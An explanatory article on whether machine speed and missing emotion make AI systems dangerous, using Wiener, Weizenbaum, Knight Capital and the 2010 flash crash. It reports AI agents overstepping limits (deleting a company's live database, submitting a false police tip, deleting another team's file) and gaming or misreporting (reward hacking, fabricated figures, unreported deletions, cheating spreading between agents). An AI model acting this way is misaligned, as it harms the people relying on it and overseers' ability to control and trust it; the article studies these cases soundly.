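# Do machine speed and lack of emotion make AI systems dangerous?

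## What is meant by machine speed and lack of emotion, and when is a risk distinct?

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often point to two differences between machines and the people they replace. Machines can act faster than anyone can follow, and most people assume they act without fear, pity or guilt. Some writers consider each trait dangerous in itself. Others answer that machines do harm when people give them the wrong goal, too much access or too few safeguards, and that speed and calm prevent accidents about as readily as they cause them. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "fast" and "unemotional" each have several meanings.

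Much of the current debate concerns large language models and the agents built from them. A large language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a series of actions toward a goal. The model proposes a step, the software around it (the "harness" or "scaffold") executes the step and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving each step. The operator sets this, so the same model can have very different levels of autonomy in different workplaces. The debate also covers trading programs and automatic emergency brakes in cars, which are far simpler than language models and usually much faster.

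### Fast thinking, fast action and fast change

Fast thinking means a short delay between receiving information and making a decision. Hardware figures are a poor guide to it. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence*, a blog post on fears of an AI takeover, notes that office computers have improved enormously over twenty years, yet their users still wait for them. Current AI agents can also be slower than people despite fast hardware. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models and 27 people 50 tasks on screens that kept changing while the player thought. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts at the games, and the best agent in 31.7%. On web tasks, such as winning a live auction under a price cap, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people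 7.3%, probably because agents take in unfamiliar written rules more quickly.

Fast action means finishing the whole job quickly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the independent evaluator METR, last updated in May 2026, reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete. This is mainly because agents take fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR gives no exact figure because the time varies greatly with the company serving the model and with the agent's set-up.

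*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) timed 48 freelancers and four AI agents on the same 16 office tasks, from checking attendance data to designing a logo. On tasks that both completed, the agents needed 88.3% less time, making them about eight and a half times as fast. They also failed more often, and when one agent could not read a set of scanned bills, it made up plausible numbers. The models are long out of date, so the ratio is a rough guide at best. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) timed three newer agents on 222 tasks with no time limit, but without a human comparison. The median run took 6, 10 or 13 minutes, depending on the agent.

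Running many agents at once also makes AI systems faster. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research ran 1,946 agents in parallel on data from mouse brains. *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they finished in 32 minutes. The researchers guess that one person would need months to a year, but nobody timed a person, and much of the gap comes from comparing one reader with nearly two thousand. Still, a supervisor would find it about as hard to keep up with many slower agents as with one fast one.

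*Machine speed*, in the sense that matters for safety, means acting or deciding faster than a person can notice, judge and intervene. Whether a machine is too fast therefore depends on both its own pace and the person's *response time*, which is the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop it. An agent that acts every ten seconds is too slow to play a fast video game, but too fast for a manager who reads its log once a week to intervene in time.

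Fast change is different from fast action. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future) lists four kinds of speed that could cause humans to lose control of events. One is the fast action just described. The others are new AI systems arriving sooner than comparable inventions did, AI producing other technologies such as weapons faster, and society changing more quickly as a result. These three can happen even if no machine acts faster than its operator. For example, if a law takes four years to pass and a technology spreads in two, the law comes late even when everyone involved works at an ordinary pace.

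### Three ways to lack an emotion

Saying that a machine lacks emotion can mean that it feels nothing, however it behaves. It can also mean that the machine has no internal state that functions like an emotion. Fear, for example, draws a person's attention to a threat, interrupts their current plan and makes some options much harder to choose. A machine could in principle have a state with those effects whether or not it felt anything, and some researchers look for such emotion-like states in language models. A third meaning is that the machine lacks only particular emotions, such as pity and guilt, while states resembling eagerness or frustration still drive its behavior. The popular comparison between an unfeeling machine and a psychopath fits this last sense best, because it concerns a lack of pity and guilt, not of all emotion.

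Emotional language is poor evidence in any of these cases. O'Reilly's *And the Word Became Mechanical* disputes a writer's claim that a computer's error message is a form of emotional expression, a way of announcing that it is stuck and does not know what to do. The disagreement is easier to handle if we keep these senses separate. A program that prints a warning and halts has a small part of what alarm does for a person, while one that prints the same warning and carries on has nothing that works like alarm. Whether the program that halts feels anything is still wide open.

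For harm to other people, an emotional state's effect on behaviour matters more than how it feels. Two machines with the same internal restraints will stop at the same points, even if only one feels anything, unless feeling changes behaviour in some way those restraints don't cover. The safety worry is therefore mostly about *emotional restraint*, the holding back of a harmful act by fear, pity, guilt or unease. The claim that a machine "has no feelings" may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether anything restrains the machine.

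### Changing one thing at a time

When a fast, unemotional program with a bad instruction and no off switch does damage, each side can blame the cause it favours. A fairer test is to hold the machine's goals, ability, permissions and safeguards fixed, change only its speed or only its emotional make-up, and see whether the harm changes in size or in kind. A trait poses a *distinct risk* if removing it would prevent the harm or change its kind. If removing it would only reduce the same harm, the trait is a *multiplier*, which enlarges damage that has another cause.

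In a hypothetical case, an electricity company tells an AI agent to disconnect customers who have not paid for 60 days, but a database error has put 3,000 paying households on the list. The agent cuts off one home per second, and the company takes 40 minutes to notice, diagnose and stop the problem. By then 2,400 homes have lost power. A clerk working from the same list at one case every five minutes would have cut off eight homes in that time. The mistake and the kind of harm are the same in both cases, so speed acts as a multiplier, here by a factor of 300.

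This conclusion can change, however, if a new kind of harm appears once the number of disconnections passes a threshold. Suppose that 2,400 angry households jam the company's telephone line, so a passer-by cannot report a fallen power cable, and it injures someone who was never on the disconnection list. At the clerk's pace, only eight households would have called, the line would have stayed open, and the injury would not have happened. Because this injury is a different kind of harm from the disconnections, speed is a distinct risk here, even though at first it only increased their number.

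The next comparison keeps the agent's speed the same and changes its emotion. One record on the list mentions a home ventilator. Many clerks would picture the patient and call. An agent with a state that functions like that pity would pause at this record and spare the patient, then cut off the other homes. Lack of pity was therefore a distinct risk for one household but not for the others. The agent's ability must stay fixed in this comparison, because if the agent didn't know that ventilators need electricity, it failed out of ignorance, and pity would not have helped.

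A one-line rule against disconnecting homes with medical equipment would also have saved the patient, even if the system felt no pity. The test identifies traits that make a difference, which need not be the only cause or the easiest thing to fix. Someone can therefore accept that coldness was a distinct risk here and still think the rule is the sensible remedy. The test can also show that a trait helps. An agent whose job was to check the list for errors would have done more good the faster it worked.

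Researchers can run the speed half of this test experimentally. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compared Jev, a model built for quick decisions, with the slower reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol on matched games. It kept the instructions, legal moves and objectives the same and changed only whether the game paused while the models computed. With the pause, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five types of game. Without it, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The study measured scores, not harms, and varied the pace of the game instead of the speed of the machine, but the same reasoning applies because machine speed is relative to its surroundings.

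The experiments also show why the test is hard to apply outside a laboratory. Speed and ability tend to change together. When Tang and colleagues paused the clock, more reasoning raised the success rates of all six models they compared. With the clock running, the same extra reasoning cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 16% to 8%. An operator who slows an agent by letting it reason for longer also changes its ability, so either change could explain a later improvement. Emotion is even harder to isolate, because a frightened person differs from a calm one in attention, memory and judgement as well as restraint.

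### Where the two worries came from

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, set out the classic version of the worry about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from programs that could beat the people who wrote them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that people may be able to understand such a machine in principle, but may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is no longer useful. A stop button does not solve this, because human action depends on feedback, and a person who lacks timely information does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with healthy muscles who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs.

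One of Wiener's examples is a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. Another is the owner of a bottle factory that is set to run at maximum output. He goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Nothing in the factory moves at electronic speed, but the owner's information is slower than his machines. Wiener concluded that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

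Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The original warning about speed is therefore mainly a warning about goals. Speed, together with irreversible actions (those whose effects nobody can reasonably undo), removes the chance to correct a badly chosen purpose. In the terms of the test, Wiener described a multiplier, though one strong enough to turn an ordinary mistake into a disaster. Later writers have made the bolder claim that speed itself is the danger. Scaruffi (2018), in *The Dangers of Machine Intelligence*, argued that thousands of understandable programs can interact too quickly for anyone to check them, and proposed speed limits for algorithms that only policing programs could exceed.

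The worry about missing emotion owes most to Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who created the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that someone can program, from choosing, which draws on judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn’t do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples of work to withhold from computers. It also gives another reason, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. That objection does not depend on emotion, since it would apply equally to a compassionate machine that nobody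 understood.

Weizenbaum's case fits the test less well than Wiener's. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reads the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only people ought to do. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes a line that supports this reading: "however intelligent machines may be made to be", some acts of thought belong to humans alone. This is a claim about what is fitting, so better results would not refute it. Weizenbaum would still have objected to a machine judge whose sentences matched a wise human judge's in every case, even though the test would detect no extra harm. The test can be used to examine a more practical claim that usually accompanies his, that a decision-maker without compassion will eventually do things to people that a compassionate one would not.

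## How much of the harm from a machine's mistake is due to its speed?

Wiener's worry is easier to put into numbers than Weizenbaum's. Suppose a machine keeps making a mistake until somebody stops it. The total harm is *H* = min(*rT*, *M*), where *r* is the harm per minute, *T* is the response time in minutes and *M* is the most harm the machine could do with the access it has. If a company gives a payment program an account holding $10,000, *M* is $10,000, however fast the program pays out and however long the accountant takes to stop it.

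The rate *r* is the number of actions per minute multiplied by the share of them that are wrong and the harm each wrong action does. Speed affects only the number of actions. Doubling the speed doubles the harm, but so does doubling the error rate or the time people take to react. Speed therefore has no separate share of the harm, just as a rectangle's width has no separate share of its area. It is more useful to ask how much harm the same mistake would have done at another speed.

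How much of the harm is due to speed depends on how quickly people respond. When the imaginary electricity company took 40 minutes to react, its agent did 300 times as much damage as a clerk would have. But the agent runs out of names after 50 minutes, and a clerk working round the clock runs out after 250 hours. If nobody notices for two weeks, either one will have cut off all 3,000 homes, although the homes will have been without power for longer if the agent did it. Speed makes the most difference when people react within minutes or hours, which is soon enough to stop a clerk but too late to stop the agent.

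Some mistakes don't fit this model. When a single irreversible action does all the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, *M* occurs all at once and there is no rate. In other cases, the harm keeps growing after the machine has finished. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers security tests in which a harmful software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Once the package was online, the number of victims depended on how often other people's computers fetched it and how soon somebody removed it, not on how fast the agent had worked.

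### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to one overlooked server.

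The router split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. For a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new routing code and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on orders that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician copying the new code to the eight servers missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag switched on Power Peg on that server, and the counter no longer stopped it.

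The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, and the harm-rate model can use that average to estimate roughly what might have happened instead.

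| Scenario | Executed trades | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual event: about 1,480 trades a second for 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million |
| Same pace, stopped after 5 minutes | about 444,000 | about $51 million |
| One order a second for 45 minutes, each leading to one trade | 2,700 | about $310,000 |
| Same pace, with an automatic halt at a $2 million position | about 1,200 | about $140,000 |

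These estimates assume that every trade cost the same, which is unlikely. Large trades push prices against the trader, so later trades tend to cost more. A common rule of thumb is that the price moves with the square root of the amount traded, which would put the loss after five minutes at about $17 million. The pace of trading also changed when Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set Power Peg running on those as well. The early minutes therefore probably cost less than average, so stopping after five minutes would have saved more than the table shows.

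A fast router that halted automatically would have lost less than one that sent an order a second and that nobody could stop for 45 minutes. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the stray positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, the account passed the limit in under a second. Knight could also have caught the fault before it did any harm. Starting at 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

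Speed may also have lengthened the response time. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but were slow to work out the cause. The monitoring tool lagged and showed inaccurate figures when trading volume was high, and the account mixed positions from several sources. Staff also had no written procedure for such an incident. A slower router would have let the monitoring tool keep up, though staff might also have taken longer to notice the stray orders.

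Knight's router would have sent wrong orders at any speed, but a faster pace multiplied them. For other investors, speed looks more like a distinct risk. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so other investors bought and sold at prices they would not otherwise have faced. At one order a second, Knight would have traded fewer than 1,800 shares in the average stock, too few to move most prices noticeably. One faulty program caused all this, whereas in the flash crash of May 2010 many firms' programs reacted to one another.

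The regulator, the SEC, blamed both speed and missing controls, writing that without appropriate controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The penalty concerned the controls. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to limit the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013). Nobody suggested that Knight should slow to one order a second, which would have made it very hard to stay in business.

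### One deletion and one false tip

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume turned out to hold the live customer database and its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* cites founder Jer Crane's written account that a single command deleted both.

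The deletion took nine seconds, but its speed explains very little of the damage. A person who typed the same command would have lost the same data, and so would an agent that waited an hour before sending it, unless somebody used that hour to check what it was about to do. The damage was so large because the agent's access token worked across every environment, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the backups sat on the same volume as the data. Crane called for stricter confirmations, narrower tokens, proper backups, simpler recovery and better guardrails, but not for a slower agent.

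The length of the outage and the age of the newest surviving backup mattered more than the nine seconds the deletion took. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident database entry with a machine-written summary. The backup was three months old, so customers had to piece together the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. With a backup from the night before, stored somewhere else, PocketOS would have lost about a day of records instead of about ninety. A cloud provider can also keep deleted data for a few days before erasing it, so that people who respond quickly can reverse the deletion.

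The agent's speed mattered even less in another case, which people took months to notice. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page was about a real unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip about having seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

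The model sent the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police heard about it on 7 October. By then a spam filter had caught the message, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that no investigator received it. Had the filter let it through, detectives might have spent time on a witness who did not exist, but they would have lost that time only as fast as they worked on the case. Writing the tip more slowly would not have changed any of this, but a daily check of the logs could have cut the delay in finding it from 72 days to one.

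Such checks take so long partly because fast agents produce more records than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found an incident from January in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Speed can therefore lengthen *T* indirectly, as well as raise *r*. But the delay is not inevitable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped or deceived, found none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could have caught all of them if anyone had applied it.

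Irreversible mistakes like the one at PocketOS seem to be a minority. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, labelled by a language model. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of them, but only 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm, and about 79% describe negligible or minor harm. Nobody has verified the complaints. The true proportions could be higher or lower, because people are more likely to post about dramatic failures and cannot post about failures they haven't noticed.

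### What autonomy adds

Knight's router, the agent at PocketOS and the model that wrote the police tip all acted without a person approving each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that this is where the danger lies, because risk to people rises with the control they hand over. They sort AI systems by how much of a program's course the model decides:

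- The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- The model chooses between paths that a developer has laid out.
- The model chooses which tool to run and what to feed it.
- The model decides which step comes next and whether to continue at all.
- The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues call a system fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code, and they think nobody should build one that can do so beyond limits set in advance. They examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and security. At the lowest level of autonomy, an inaccurate model gives a wrong answer. At higher levels, the same inaccuracy leads it to pick the wrong tool, and in an agent that takes many steps, each error becomes the starting point for the next. Security also gets harder to maintain. Developers can block an agent from contacting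 outsiders, for example, as long as they decide which functions exist, but an agent that writes its own code may create ways to do so that they never thought of.

They found that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for other values, such as efficiency. They also report the opposing view that very capable machines could make up for human error and irrationality, and respond by drawing on the history of nuclear false alarms. In 1980 computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

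In the harm-rate model, autonomy mainly affects *T*. A person who approves every step can stop the first bad one, provided they understand what they are approving. Waiting for approval also slows the machine to the person's pace, which lowers *r*. A machine can do damage at machine speed only if someone has allowed it to act without waiting for approval. Much of the danger of speed therefore depends on autonomy, but a slow autonomous agent with the right token could also have deleted PocketOS's database.

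The evidence for a steady rise in risk from one level to the next is thin. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, but did not count accidents at each level. Knight also fits their scale poorly, because its router contained no learned model and planned nothing, yet Knight lost far more money than PocketOS could have. Nobody approved the router's orders, so it was highly autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it had very little ability to choose its own course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can also cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. It warns against any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because different kinds of disaster work differently. The same caution applies to the harm-rate model, which fits few cases other than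 one machine repeating one mistake.

Access can also matter more than an agent's place on the scale. If PocketOS's agent had been given a token that worked only in the staging environment, it would have had the same freedom to plan, write commands and run them, but it would have deleted only some test data.

### What disposition adds

Agents that work at machine speed with the same permissions still differ in how readily they break a rule to finish a job. At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on "reward hacking", in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look complete. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a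 goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In one run, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 62.8%, nearly 80 times the lowest. Differences in speed are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. For example, the three agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed differed in speed by only about a factor of two.

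If an operator gave each of the two extreme models 1,000 such tasks a day, one would cheat about 8 times and the other about 628 times. To get the second model down to 8, the operator would have to cut its workload to about 13 tasks a day. Choosing the better-behaved model would therefore reduce cheating as much as slowing the worse one nearly 80-fold. Agents probably have less reason to cheat in everyday work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, so both numbers may be lower in practice.

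Other tests also show differences between models, though smaller ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. An AI monitor read the transcripts and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. According to the same report, the institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

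Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, was more destructive in Anthropic's safety tests than at least one of its successors. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on those tests, gives a destructive-action rate of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview. Testers had written the beginning of the models' responses, so these are not rates for normal use, but they suggest that a different model with the same token might have been less likely to delete the volume.

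None of these comparisons isolates speed, because the models also differ in size, training and ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a line that Google builds to be quick and cheap, and we can't tell from a ranking whether it cheated so often because of its small size, its training or the shorter time it spends reasoning. A cheating rate also doesn't measure harm, since an agent that games a harmless test counts the same as one that deletes a colleague's file. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That is plausible, but Gray Swan's averages can't confirm it, because they don't cover how the same models behave in more dangerous work.

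A model's cheating rate also depends on whether the agents around it cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated when they saw the teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone might therefore cheat much more often in a team.

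A better experiment would run one model on the same tasks twice, adding a delay before each action in one run, with the same monitor able to interrupt both. The researchers would measure damage instead of cheating, then repeat the comparison with only the training changed, and again with only the permissions changed. Under the harm-rate model, the delay would greatly reduce the harm from a repeated mistake like Knight's if the monitor needed several minutes to react. It would help with a single deletion like the one at PocketOS only if the monitor read the command before the delay ended.

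## What happens when fast machines react to one another?

Knight Capital's router would have sent the same wrong orders whatever other traders did. Machines can also do damage when none of them is faulty, because each responds to what another has just done. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, and each uses a program that sets its price 1% below the other shop's. Both programs do exactly what their owners asked, and after 69 price changes the price has halved. At one change a day, that takes about ten weeks, and one of the owners will probably notice, but at one change a second it takes just over a minute.

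Feedback is positive if each reaction enlarges the last change, as it does here, and negative if each reaction shrinks it. Markets contain both kinds. As an example of negative feedback, Angel (2014), in *When Finance Meets Physics*, gives market makers, who steady the price by buying when others want to sell. Momentum traders, who buy what is rising and sell what is falling, add positive feedback.

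Suppose each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor *g*. After *n* trips, a disturbance of size *x* becomes *xgⁿ*, where *n* is the response time divided by the length of one trip. If *g* is 1.1 and a trip takes a minute, a price dip of 1% grows to 1.6% in five minutes. If a trip takes ten seconds, the dip grows to about 17% in the same time. When a machine repeats one mistake, doubling its speed doubles the harm, but doubling the speed of this loop squares the factor by which the dip grows, until traders run out of money or something else stops them.

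If *g* is below 1, speed helps by making the dip fade sooner. When *g* is 0.9, 59% of the dip remains after five minutes of one-minute trips, but only 4% remains after five minutes of ten-second trips. So a fast loop isn't necessarily dangerous, but speed can make it so by pushing *g* above 1, for instance if the people who would have bought at the lower price can't act in time. Much of the research on fast trading is, in effect, about whether this happens.

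### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, usually for a small margin on each trade. In early May 2010 they did about a third of the trading in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. On the afternoon of 6 May, with share prices already falling, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on its shares. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), on what happened next.

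The fund company used a program to make the sale, starting at 2.32 p.m. New York time. It was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. At first, high-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought much of what it sold. But they don't keep large holdings, and they soon tried to sell too, often to each other. As Turiel and Aste (2022) explain in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, this created a feedback loop. The resales raised the trading volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

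A rough calculation shows how strong such a loop could be. Suppose other trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. The factor *g* is then 0.09*k*, and total volume settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*k*) a minute. With *k* = 1 that is 10% more than *B*, with *k* = 5 it is 82% more, and with *k* = 10 it is ten times *B*. If *k* is above about 11, volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left. If the fund company had told the program to sell a fixed 500 contracts a minute, *g* would have been zero, however fast everyone else traded.

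By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term sellers as a whole had sold about 80,000, and long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Turiel and Aste note that most participants' systems had automatically stopped trading when the sudden price move hit their risk limits, and Angel adds that several high-frequency firms withdrew because they no longer trusted their data feeds. Each halt was prudent for the firm itself, but together the halts removed the negative feedback that normally steadies the price. At 28 seconds past 2.45, the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

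At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until 2.51 as the price rose.

Many individual shares were still falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2.40 levels. Many of the orders came from small investors, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell. By 3.08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades as clearly erroneous.

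### Did speed cause the crash?

The seller denied that its order was to blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it pointed out that the E-mini rose during its trades. That fits the contracts it sold after the pause, which may have been more than half of them, but it doesn't show that selling the first 35,000 did no harm.

The order was also small relative to the day's trading. Its 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the day's volume, which Duffy (2010), in testimony for CME, put at 5.7 million E-minis. But by Kirilenko and colleagues' count, market makers and high-frequency traders together were willing to hold only about 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the order. A sale that is small relative to the volume can still overwhelm the traders who have to absorb it, because much of the volume is the same contracts changing hands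 again.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from trading on the previous three days, then measured second by second how these accounts' holdings moved with the price. The relationship did not change significantly while the price collapsed. As usual, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price fell further. The slower market makers did change their pattern, and the regulators reported that fewer of them took part during parts of the crash.

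These results count against the idea that the fast programs switched to special behaviour during the crash. They don't show that the programs were harmless, since the same behaviour can have different effects in a calm market and a one-sided one. For example, high-frequency traders tend to trade just ahead of price changes. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of all sales that used up standing buy orders, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the price dropped. This costs slower traders a little money when buy orders are plentiful, but it may make the next drop come sooner when hardly any are left. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the way holdings and prices moved together.

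In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014) built an artificial market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and ran it 50 times for 1,200 simulated minutes. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. Each run had 8.8 flash crashes on average. When the researchers removed the fast traders, there were no flash crashes and prices were a quarter as volatile.

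In this model, a fast trader becomes active when the price has moved by more than that trader's own threshold, and then buys or sells at random with equal probability. All the active traders will sell one time in eight if there are three of them, but only about one time in a thousand if there are ten. Crashes therefore tended to happen when few fast traders were active, most of them sold, and their own large orders had opened a wide gap between buying and selling prices. The crash then activated many more fast traders, their orders split about evenly, and the price recovered.

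However, the fast traders also follow different rules from the slow traders and place larger orders, and they are fast only in that they move after the slow traders in each simulated minute. Slow traders with the same rules might cause the same crashes. The simulation therefore tests a style of trading that goes with speed, and speed itself only indirectly. An earlier simulation that Turiel and Aste review gives a more balanced picture. In it, the price fell much less if the researchers reduced either the number of fast traders or the size of the big sell order.

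On this evidence, speed at least greatly amplified the fall. The fall needed both intermediaries who could not hold many contracts and a large seller who ignored the price, neither of which depends on computers. Economists have models in which a rush of sell orders overwhelms human market makers in the same way. But without fast machines, the contracts could hardly have changed hands so many times in 13 minutes, and people would have had more time to notice that shares were selling at absurd prices.

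### Crashes too short to watch

Small flash crashes are common. The data company Nanex defined a mini flash crash as a run of at least ten price changes in the same direction, up or down, that moves a share's price by 0.8% or more within 1.5 seconds. One count found 18,520 of them in US shares between 2006 and 2011, and *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, a later study, puts the rate at about a dozen a day.

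In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued that faster trading produces a new regime "as humans lose the ability to intervene in real time", rather than just speeding up familiar behaviour. If they are right, speed is a distinct risk here, because a slower market would not behave this way.

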